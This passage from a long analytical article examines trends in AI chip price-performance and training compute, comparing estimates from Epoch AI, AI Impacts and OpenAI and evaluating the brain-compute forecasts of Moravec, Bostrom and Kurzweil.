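In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted trends to their 32-bit speed per dollar. For all 470, the doubling time was 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the GPUs with the highest price-performance in each month, it was 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). For the 26 that AI researchers commonly used, it was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13).

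The slower rate for the best GPUs helps reconcile the study with AI Impacts, which had also tracked the most cost-effective hardware. A doubling time of 2.95 years means tenfold growth in 9.8 years, just under AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years.

The faster rate for AI research is less informative. It is not statistically different from the overall rate, and Epoch AI suggests that researchers may have moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. If older AI papers used average gaming cards and recent ones used the best GPUs available, the trend would reflect changes in what researchers bought as well as progress in hardware. Epoch AI concluded that 2.5 years was the most reliable estimate of the doubling time and that anything below two years or above three was implausible. That range excludes "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double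 every 1.1 years. Huang was describing speed, not speed per dollar, but the two grew at nearly the same rate in this data.

### Spending-weighted growth since 2023

Epoch AI's current figure answers a different question. It measures what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter:

price-performance = total speed of all chips sold ÷ total amount spent on them

Epoch AI applied this to 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, giving more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

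Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The table averages Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, with the H100's price-performance at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share of spending on Blackwell | Average performance per dollar |
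|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Early 2024 | 72% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

By the end of 2025, the average had almost reached 2.33, the score of the best Blackwell chip, the GB300. Buyers could gain little more by switching to it, and growth in the last quarter was only about 2%. Another large rise would require a newer generation of chips or a shift toward other suppliers.

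Price-performance improves in jumps, so three years is a short period for measuring its trend. It rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The line fitted to all twelve quarters is steeper because the values stayed low for the first half and rose quickly in the second. The interval of 36% to 66% covers uncertainty about the trend within those years, but not the possibility that those years were atypical.

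Epoch AI's earlier estimates were lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a rate equivalent to a doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI used 37% on its dashboard, a doubling every 2.2 years, before switching to 49%. The 37% estimate is just inside the interval for the 49% estimate, and the 30% estimate is outside it.

The 30% estimate differs in both method and dates. Epoch AI compared leading data center GPUs at their release prices, counting each model once however many units it sold. The price was one eighth of the cost of a complete eight-GPU server, including the connections between GPUs, while the new estimate counts only the chip. The older analysis also adjusted for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry, while the new one uses consumer prices. The older analysis came out in October 2024, before Blackwell had reached buyers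 in quantity. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each change contributed, but the Blackwell jump is clearly a large part of the difference, because without it the new method would have given a far lower rate than the old one.

| Source | Hardware and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers of all kinds, 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts | Most cost-effective GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
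| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | Chips used for AI, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 2.1 years |
| Rahman | Leading data center GPUs, with server | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold in 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 1.7 years |

### From the P100 to the GB300

Comparing two Nvidia chips released nine years apart avoids relying on a short period. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 36-fold, or 37-fold using Epoch AI's unrounded numbers. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years, which equals growth of 49% a year.

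This rate matches the rate since 2023 partly because both calculations include the Blackwell jump. The starting point also matters, because the P100 was the last of Nvidia's leading data center chips without tensor cores, so any comparison starting there includes the full benefit of adding them. Epoch AI reports that the H100, released in 2022, already did 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, although its price was six times as high. A 17-fold gain in six years is a doubling every 1.5 years. Yet the same overview puts the general rate since the early 2010s at a doubling every 2.5 years, which would be only about a fivefold gain over those six years.

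If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, it grows 59-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years. The faster rate is better supported for the chips that AI companies actually buy. The slower rate is safer for a forecaster who thinks tensor cores were a one-time gain.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Some people expect much more than either rate. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar over the 20th century. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil's line curves upward, so the doubling time itself gets shorter. The post fits a curve in which the logarithm of price-performance grows exponentially:

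log(price-performance) = a + b × cᵗ, with b positive and c greater than 1

On this curve, the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023. Extending the curve to 2030 gives a roughly thousandfold gain over 2023, while ordinary exponential growth gives about tenfold.

The argument for the curve is that each computing technology starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and a new one has always replaced it. Studies of GPUs cover only one of these technologies, so their results may reflect its leveling off rather than the long-run trend. According to the post, ten-year forecasts that assumed a constant doubling time would have been too low every time over the past century.

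The long record gives this some support. AI Impacts notes that growth before 1940 was small in one series and negative in another, and that by the 1980s and 1990s it was about 80% a year. But Nordhaus's average of 55% a year since 1940, combined with the slow 1960s and 1970s, implies growth of about 60% a year in the 1940s and 1950s, so growth was fast, then slow, then fast again. A rising curve could fit this pattern, but a straight line from 1940 onward with variations around it fits about as naturally.

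Readers of the post raised several objections. One reader, an AI researcher and former chip designer, found that successive hundredfold improvements had taken six years (1997 to 2003), nine years (to 2012) and eleven years (to 2023). The doubling time had therefore lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. These figures come from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts had called "dubious" after failing to confirm its 2015 entry, so they are not decisive evidence of a slowdown.

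Others pointed out that the curve was fitted by eye, which its author admitted, and that a supporting table mixed different number formats. Another objection was that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how efficient computers can become. A reader suggested that a practical computer would need at least a hundred times the thermal energy per bit, or about 4×10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. An H100 is still far from that limit. It uses about 3.5×10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation, nearly a million times as much, though each operation erases many bits.

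The author replied that chip prices could fall even if chips improved slowly. They have some room to fall, because profit reportedly made up 80% to 90% of the selling price of Nvidia's GPUs. But eliminating a 90% margin would cut the price tenfold, and only once, while the curve requires a thousandfold improvement. The post's data point for 2023 was also a cheap AMD gaming card, not an Nvidia GPU, and AMD's operating profit that year was only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

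Price-performance has grown more slowly since the post than it projected. A doubling time of 0.93 years, even if it never shortened, implies nearly eightfold growth between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold growth. The comparison is imperfect, since the post tracks very cheap hardware and Epoch AI tracks average purchases, but the gap is large. A new computing technology could still return growth to the post's curve, but the curve can't be used to predict when one will arrive.

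### Why price-performance and density diverge

Speed per dollar can grow faster than density because designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.89 years, while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. Over ten years, those rates multiply the number of transistors by 11 and the speed by 20. Clock speed did not change significantly, so the difference must have come mainly from better use of the transistors.

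Using shorter numbers increases speed further. Multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n² one-bit products, so halving the length cuts the multiplication work to a quarter. The chip also has to move the numbers, and that work only halves. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the length doubles a chip's speed. Tensor cores add to the gain by carrying out a whole block of multiplications and additions with one instruction, so less of the chip is busy fetching instructions and storing intermediate results. An eightfold gain from 16-bit tensor cores equals three doublings, or about seven years of ordinary growth in 32-bit speed.

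Packaging memory and several pieces of silicon close together shortens the distance data travels, which lets a chip run nearer to its peak speed. It adds less to peak speed per dollar, because the buyer pays for every piece.

Most of the gain from shorter numbers has already happened. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice more would leave a single bit. Epoch AI's 49% figure does not depend on further shortening, because its measure multiplies speed by the number of bits. But studies that count operations in the shortest available format include a gain that must eventually stop.

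Price-performance can also get worse while chips improve. If a new chip is 40% faster but costs 50% more, a dollar buys 7% less speed. Price increases do not necessarily reflect production costs. Epoch AI describes high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip, as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. A shortage of one component can raise the price of the whole chip, regardless of how many transistors fit on the silicon.

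Government policy also affects the average. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, to comply with US export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and at the start of 2025 it accounted for more than a tenth of the spending Epoch AI tracked.

Supplier margins have a larger effect. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google has its TPUs made for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies. If Epoch AI counted those at their sale price, measured price-performance would fall even though the chips hadn't changed.

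A change in a supplier's profit margin can affect price-performance as much as years of technical progress. Suppose a supplier raises its margin from 50% to 80% of the selling price. A chip that costs $6,000 to make then sells for $30,000 instead of $12,000, which cancels more than two years of growth at a doubling time of 1.7 years. If competition later brought the margin back to 50%, price-performance would see a one-time 2.5-fold rise without any improvement in the hardware.

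## Early forecasts based on computation per dollar: Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

The best-known early AI timelines combined price-performance with an estimate of how fast the brain computes. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published versions of the argument between 1998 and 2005. It has four premises:

1. The brain performs a certain number of operations per second.
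2. The computing speed that a dollar buys keeps doubling at a known rate.
3. Human-level AI becomes practical when a machine of a certain price matches the brain's speed.
4. The software arrives together with the hardware, or soon after.

The first three premises give a date for the hardware, and the fourth turns it into a date for AI.

### Three versions of the argument

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10⁹ instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach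 that speed in the 2020s.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's wiring. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second, about 6 doublings below the lower bound and 17 below the unrounded upper bound.

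Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* collects estimates, based on simulations of parts of the brain, that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. He used 10¹⁶ to be safe. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he predicted that $1,000 would buy this speed by around 2020. The book projects that ordinary personal computers will reach it in 2025, and Kurzweil arrived at the earlier date by also counting specialized chips and idle computers on the internet.

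| | Moravec (1998) | Bostrom (1998) | Kurzweil (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain estimate, operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Machine | $1,000 computer | Fastest supercomputer | $1,000 computer |
| Doubling time | 12 months, down from 24 | 12 or 18 months | About 12 months, and shrinking |
| Date for the hardware | 2020s | 2004–2008 or 2015–2024 | About 2020 |
| Date for AI | Before about 2050 | Possibly by 2033 | 2029 |

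Bostrom was arguing one side of the debate when he gave his date. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence (AI far smarter than the best human minds) by 2033 at less than 50%.

### How fast the brain computes

The retina may not represent the rest of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a collection of readers' responses, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually regular and optimized. The brain also has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume lowers the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³. Sandberg took this ratio to mean that Moravec's figure was too low, but it implies that the figure was too high. Sandberg's separate count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex did give a higher number, 10¹⁶.

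Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also cited chess in support of his estimate for the brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the match does little to confirm the estimate.

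Kurzweil put the requirement at 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the detailed behavior of individual neurons. The estimates therefore span seven orders of magnitude, or 23 doublings. Kurzweil thought such errors hardly mattered, because a brain estimate that was a thousand times too low would delay his forecast by only about eight years. That is true if price-performance doubles about every ten months. If it doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, the same error would delay the forecast by 17 years.

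### From transistors to speed to price

Bostrom initially described Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months. In a note, he acknowledged that the original law concerned transistor density, and proposed redefining it as computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar in case density and speed stopped growing together. That happened a few years later, so the correction was useful. However, his dates still follow the speed of the fastest supercomputer, which depends on how much governments will spend as well as how much computing power a dollar buys.

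Kurzweil (2001) defended his choice of measure at more length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotting instructions per second per $1,000 for 49 machines built during the 20th century. Before 1950, this quantity doubled every three years. It was doubling every two years by the 1960s and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he regarded integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, so showing that transistors will stop shrinking is not enough to refute him.

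The essay also calculates a faster doubling from transistor counts. Kurzweil reasoned that a chip with twice as many transistors also runs twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every 24 months, or doubles every 12. But under Dennard scaling, speed rose only about 1.4-fold each time the transistor count doubled. Computing power would then have grown 2.8-fold in 24 months, doubling every 16 months.

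*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of choosing trends that fit his theory. The review lists clock speed among the exponential trends in the 2005 book, but the clock speed trend had just ended.

Moravec's forecast is just as sensitive to the doubling time. By his account, $1,000 bought one million instructions per second in 1990, which is 26.6 doublings short of his brain estimate. He gave historical doubling times of two years for the period after the Second World War, 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, a $1,000 computer would reach his brain estimate in 2043, 2030 and 2017 respectively.

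### What the budget does to the date

Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what millions of people could do more cheaply. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom said the relevant quantity was the computing power that $100 million could buy. This difference in budget is why the same estimate of 10¹⁴ led Moravec to the 2020s and Bostrom to 2004–2008.

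A larger budget moves the hardware date forward by

years gained = doubling time × log₂(new budget ÷ old budget)

| Budget instead of $1,000 | Doublings gained | Years gained, 1-year doubling | Years gained, 1.7-year doubling | Years gained, 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10.0 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| $100 million | 16.6 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| $1 billion | 19.9 | 20 | 34 | 40 |

Bostrom mentions a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy had ordered for 2000, which would perform 10¹³ operations per second and cost $85 million. At that price, $1 billion would have bought 1.2×10¹⁴ operations per second, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. A forecaster who assumed a billion-dollar budget could therefore have predicted brain-equivalent hardware in 2000.

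Moravec changed his own assumed budget several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled the following sequence:

| Period | Brain estimate, operations per second | Assumed machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project costing a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
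| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

If "a few billion" means $3 billion, the computing speed Moravec required per dollar rose about 300-million-fold, or 28 doublings. The smaller budget accounts for three quarters of those doublings, and the higher brain estimate for the rest. He had also been more optimistic in the late 1970s than he later remembered. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, he thought a millionfold gap in computing power could close in ten years. Closing it through price-performance alone would have required computation per dollar to double every six months.

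The $1,000 budget makes sense for forecasting when robots will become cheaper than workers throughout the economy, but less sense for forecasting when someone will build the first one. Moravec pointed out that developers can train a robot once and copy what it has learned to any number of others, so they can spread a very large initial cost over all the copies.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI research, funders shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would each have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total funding would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He added that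 "Maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers far more computing power. AI companies later did this on a scale his forecast did not include.

### What $1,000 bought in 2025

Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate, at least for parallel arithmetic. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so his $1,000 is about $2,000 in 2025 dollars. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, has a peak speed of about 1.05×10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. An AMD card listed in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* offered about 50% more speed per dollar in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

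These prices cover only the card, and the speeds are theoretical peaks. Moravec rated computers by their results on benchmarks for general-purpose processors. A desktop processor with 16 cores running at 5 GHz and completing four instructions per cycle performs 3.2×10¹¹ instructions per second, about 1/300 of what he predicted. In 1998 he expected specialized hardware to have only a temporary advantage over general-purpose computers, but his forecast came true because that advantage lasted for the arithmetic that neural networks need.

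Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. His $1,000 in 2005 dollars is about $1,650 in 2025 dollars. At the RTX 5090's price per operation, this buys 9×10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers or 7×10¹⁴ on 8-bit numbers. His forecast of 10¹⁶ is about 115 times the first figure and about 14 times the second. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the same budget will buy 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second in late 2031.

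Kurzweil put personal computers in 2005 at a little over 10⁹ operations per second, so his forecast of 10¹⁶ required up to 23 doublings. Even by his later date of 2025, that meant a doubling about every ten months. Actual growth to 7×10¹⁴ was almost as fast, at one doubling a year, but much of it came from moving from ordinary processors to GPUs and using numbers with fewer bits. Kurzweil deserves some credit for expecting specialized chips to help. But he also expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over when Moore's law ended, and no such technology has replaced silicon chips.

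Supercomputers improved about as fast as Bostrom predicted. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, enough to meet his lower estimate for the brain on schedule. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, also on schedule. The record speed doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005, even though clock speeds had stopped rising, because builders connected many more processors.

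### Running a mind and training one

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all counted the compute needed to run a mind but not to train one, although they expected their machines to learn. Moravec came closest to including training. He imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's computing power, which would process large training sets and pass the results to the robots.

Grok 4's training used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second about 160,000 years. Moravec's factory computer, though a thousand times faster, would still be far too slow, at 160 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 580,000 of the $1,000 computers, at a cost of $580 million. The date at which one person can afford a brain-speed machine is therefore a poor guide to when a company can train a capable model. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in 2020,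 estimated training compute directly.

The estimates for running a mind look more reasonable. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each piece of text it produces. If it uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 pieces a second, it needs about 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the brain. Language models do not do everything a brain does, but the comparison does not suggest that his estimate was much too low for useful mental work.

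### Whether software follows hardware

Moravec took his evidence for the fourth premise from the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because researchers were buying ever cheaper machines. After 1990, the computing power available to researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country.

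Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided such problems because they required so much computation. He said they worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, which faster hardware would not necessarily help solve. The success of language models favors Moravec here, though Hanson's distinction still has some merit. The models do need enormous amounts of knowledge, but they acquire it by training on text, so a shortage of knowledge becomes largely a shortage of compute and data.

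Bostrom and Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. He also wrote that backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network according to its errors and is now used to train the largest language models, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons.

Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was more controversial than the hardware. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he allowed about nine years between the two, from 2020 to 2029. He expected the software that soon because the resolution of brain scanners and the databases built from their scans were doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) points out that he never compared this progress with hardware progress in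 terms of years, so the progress could be exponential and the software could still arrive late.

The record since 2005 counts against any short, fixed delay between hardware and software. Supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain by 2005, and Bostrom expected leading AI laboratories to have similar machines within ten years. No one had built human-level AI by 2015. Defenders of the argument can reply that Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ was too low or that researchers needed more machines for experiments, but either reply changes the compute requirement behind the original date.

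### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil separately calculated 2045 as the year of the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life. He multiplied computation per dollar by world spending on computers. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year, so each year's new machines would perform 10²⁶ operations per second, equal to his estimate for all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

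AI Impacts finds no clear reason why a billion times should be the threshold, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The growth rate is a larger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years requires a doubling every five months. Kurzweil thought specialized chips and idle computers might raise the starting point to 10²⁰, but even then speed would have to double every eight months. The 8-bit speed that $1,000 bought in 2025 is 37 doublings short of 10²⁶, which would take until about 2088 at 1.7 years per doubling.

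In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil repeated his prediction of human-level intelligence by 2029. The date is still open, and whether the prediction succeeds depends on how it is worded. One version requires a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by its answers. Another, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, requires an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do," a far harder standard. Kurzweil's record does not settle whether the prediction will come true, since he rated his own accuracy at 86% in 2010 and some independent estimates are much lower.

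Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 looks more plausible in 2026 than it did to many critics in 2005. If the trend that Kwa and colleagues found continues, the time horizon for software tasks could reach a working month by 2029. But success in 2029 would not show that Kurzweil's hardware argument was right, because his $1,000 computer is behind schedule and developers have made up the difference by spending hundreds of thousands of times that amount on training.

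## Training compute: why it grows far faster than chips improve

Training compute grows faster than price-performance because developers keep using more chips and running them longer. The growth rate therefore depends mostly on how fast they raise their budgets, and budgets can change much more abruptly than chip technology.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers rarely publish the compute of a training run, so researchers work it out from other facts. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) describes two methods. One is to count the arithmetic:

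training compute = operations to process one example × 3 × number of examples processed

The factor of 3 covers a forward pass, which produces the network's answer, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. A language model's forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3×10²³ FLOP.

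The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × length of run

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and OpenAI usually assumed a third. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a peak speed of about 1.6×10¹² FLOP/s each. The hardware method gives a training compute of 5.0×10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting the arithmetic operations gives 4.7×10¹⁷.

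The two methods agree less well for a 2016 system that searched automatically for good network designs, where they differ by 40%. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size matter much less over a long trend than for growth over a single year. If the last system in OpenAI's 2018 series had used a third of the estimated compute, the doubling time over the whole series would rise only from 3.4 months to 3.7.

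### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI applied these methods to 15 systems. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year.

In its original announcement, which AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI put the doubling time of training compute at 3.5 months. It compared this with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which would have produced only 12-fold growth over the same period. OpenAI later changed the comparison to a two-year doubling time and 7-fold growth. It also extended the record back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

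Faster chips contributed little to the growth in training compute after 2012. The 2016 design-search system ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. It used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet for five times as long, and each chip was 2.7 times as fast, so its training compute was more than 5,000 times AlexNet's.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this growth. The trend required ten times as much computation every year, but computation was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so nearly all the growth had to come from higher spending. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of the country's output. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five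 to six. Carey inverted a rate in this calculation, which makes the results up to half a year too long. Even if new hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could continue for only three or four more years.

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the finding made rapid progress in AI less likely. A 2019 post, *On AI and Compute*, summarizes his argument. People already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken 300,000 times as much compute, a given increase in compute produced less progress than they had thought, and the growth in compute would soon have to slow.

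The post answers with the equation capability = compute × algorithms. If people underestimated compute but judged capability correctly, algorithms must be worse than they believed. But they may also have underestimated capability. One reader added that Garfinkel's point applies most to forecasters who had extrapolated visible progress without knowing how fast compute was growing. Those forecasters should move their dates later, while someone waiting for compute to reach a fixed requirement should have moved the date earlier, at least for as long as the trend lasted.

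### What the 2018 rate predicted for 2025

Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately after Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee in 2018 that the trend would continue for another five years. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6×10²³ FLOP in October 2017, and xAI released Grok 4 93 months later, in July 2025. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 27 times in that period and reached 2.8×10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

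The 2018 rate predicts 2.8×10³¹ FLOP, about 55,000 times too much. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at a third of their peak speed, would need about 65 years to perform that many operations. A two-year doubling predicts 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, about 200 times too little. Training compute actually doubled every eight months between the two systems.

A larger study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), shows the main reason for the overshoot. It covers 123 systems and fits separate trends to ordinary systems and to a group of unusually large ones.

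| Systems | Period | Number in the fit | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17–29 months |
| Ordinary | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Unusually large | Late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The growth rate changed around 2010 without a jump in compute, so the data do not show exactly when it changed. Starting the fit in 2012 gives nearly the same result. In late 2015, however, a few large companies began training systems with about 100 times as much compute as others of the time. The first was DeepMind's AlphaGo.

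OpenAI's series began with an ordinary system and ended with an unusually large one, so a one-time jump in budgets looked like steady growth. Removing a factor of 100 for that jump from the 300,000-fold increase leaves 3,000-fold growth in about five years, a doubling every 5.4 months. The jump also explains why another researcher, Lyzhov, concluded in 2021 that growth had stalled. Lyzhov measured from the large systems of 2017 and found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

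Sevilla and colleagues sorted the systems into the two groups by intuition, then justified the division statistically. They were not confident that the groups are truly distinct, and their rate for the large systems is based on only 16 of them. The doubling time of about six months for systems in general is more reliable, because it barely changes when the large ones are included.

### The current rate

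Later estimates still depend on the choice of models and dates. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted trends to a database three times as large. A model counts as "notable" if it has, for example, many citations, a record result or wide use.

| Models | Window | Annual factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
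| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The growth rate of 9.5× a year for language models has the same flaw as OpenAI's 2018 figure. Language models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5× a year. The AlphaGo systems are poor starting points because most of their compute went to simulating games, which isn't part of training language models.

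Epoch AI checked its summary figure of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection for December 2023 was 4×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, was 5×10²⁵. However, Gemini Ultra was in the data used to estimate the growth rate, which weakens the check. Rates fitted only to models released before GPT-3 ranged from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, which gives a wider projection for the same month, from 2×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP.

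Epoch AI's November 2026 figure of 5× a year has a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, or doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was a little over 4× a year, near the low end. Epoch AI said in its May 2026 analysis that it had limited data on closed models since early 2025, so the 5× figure mainly describes growth up to then. If growth has continued at 5×, a developer should have completed a training run of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

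### Spending, cheaper computation and longer runs

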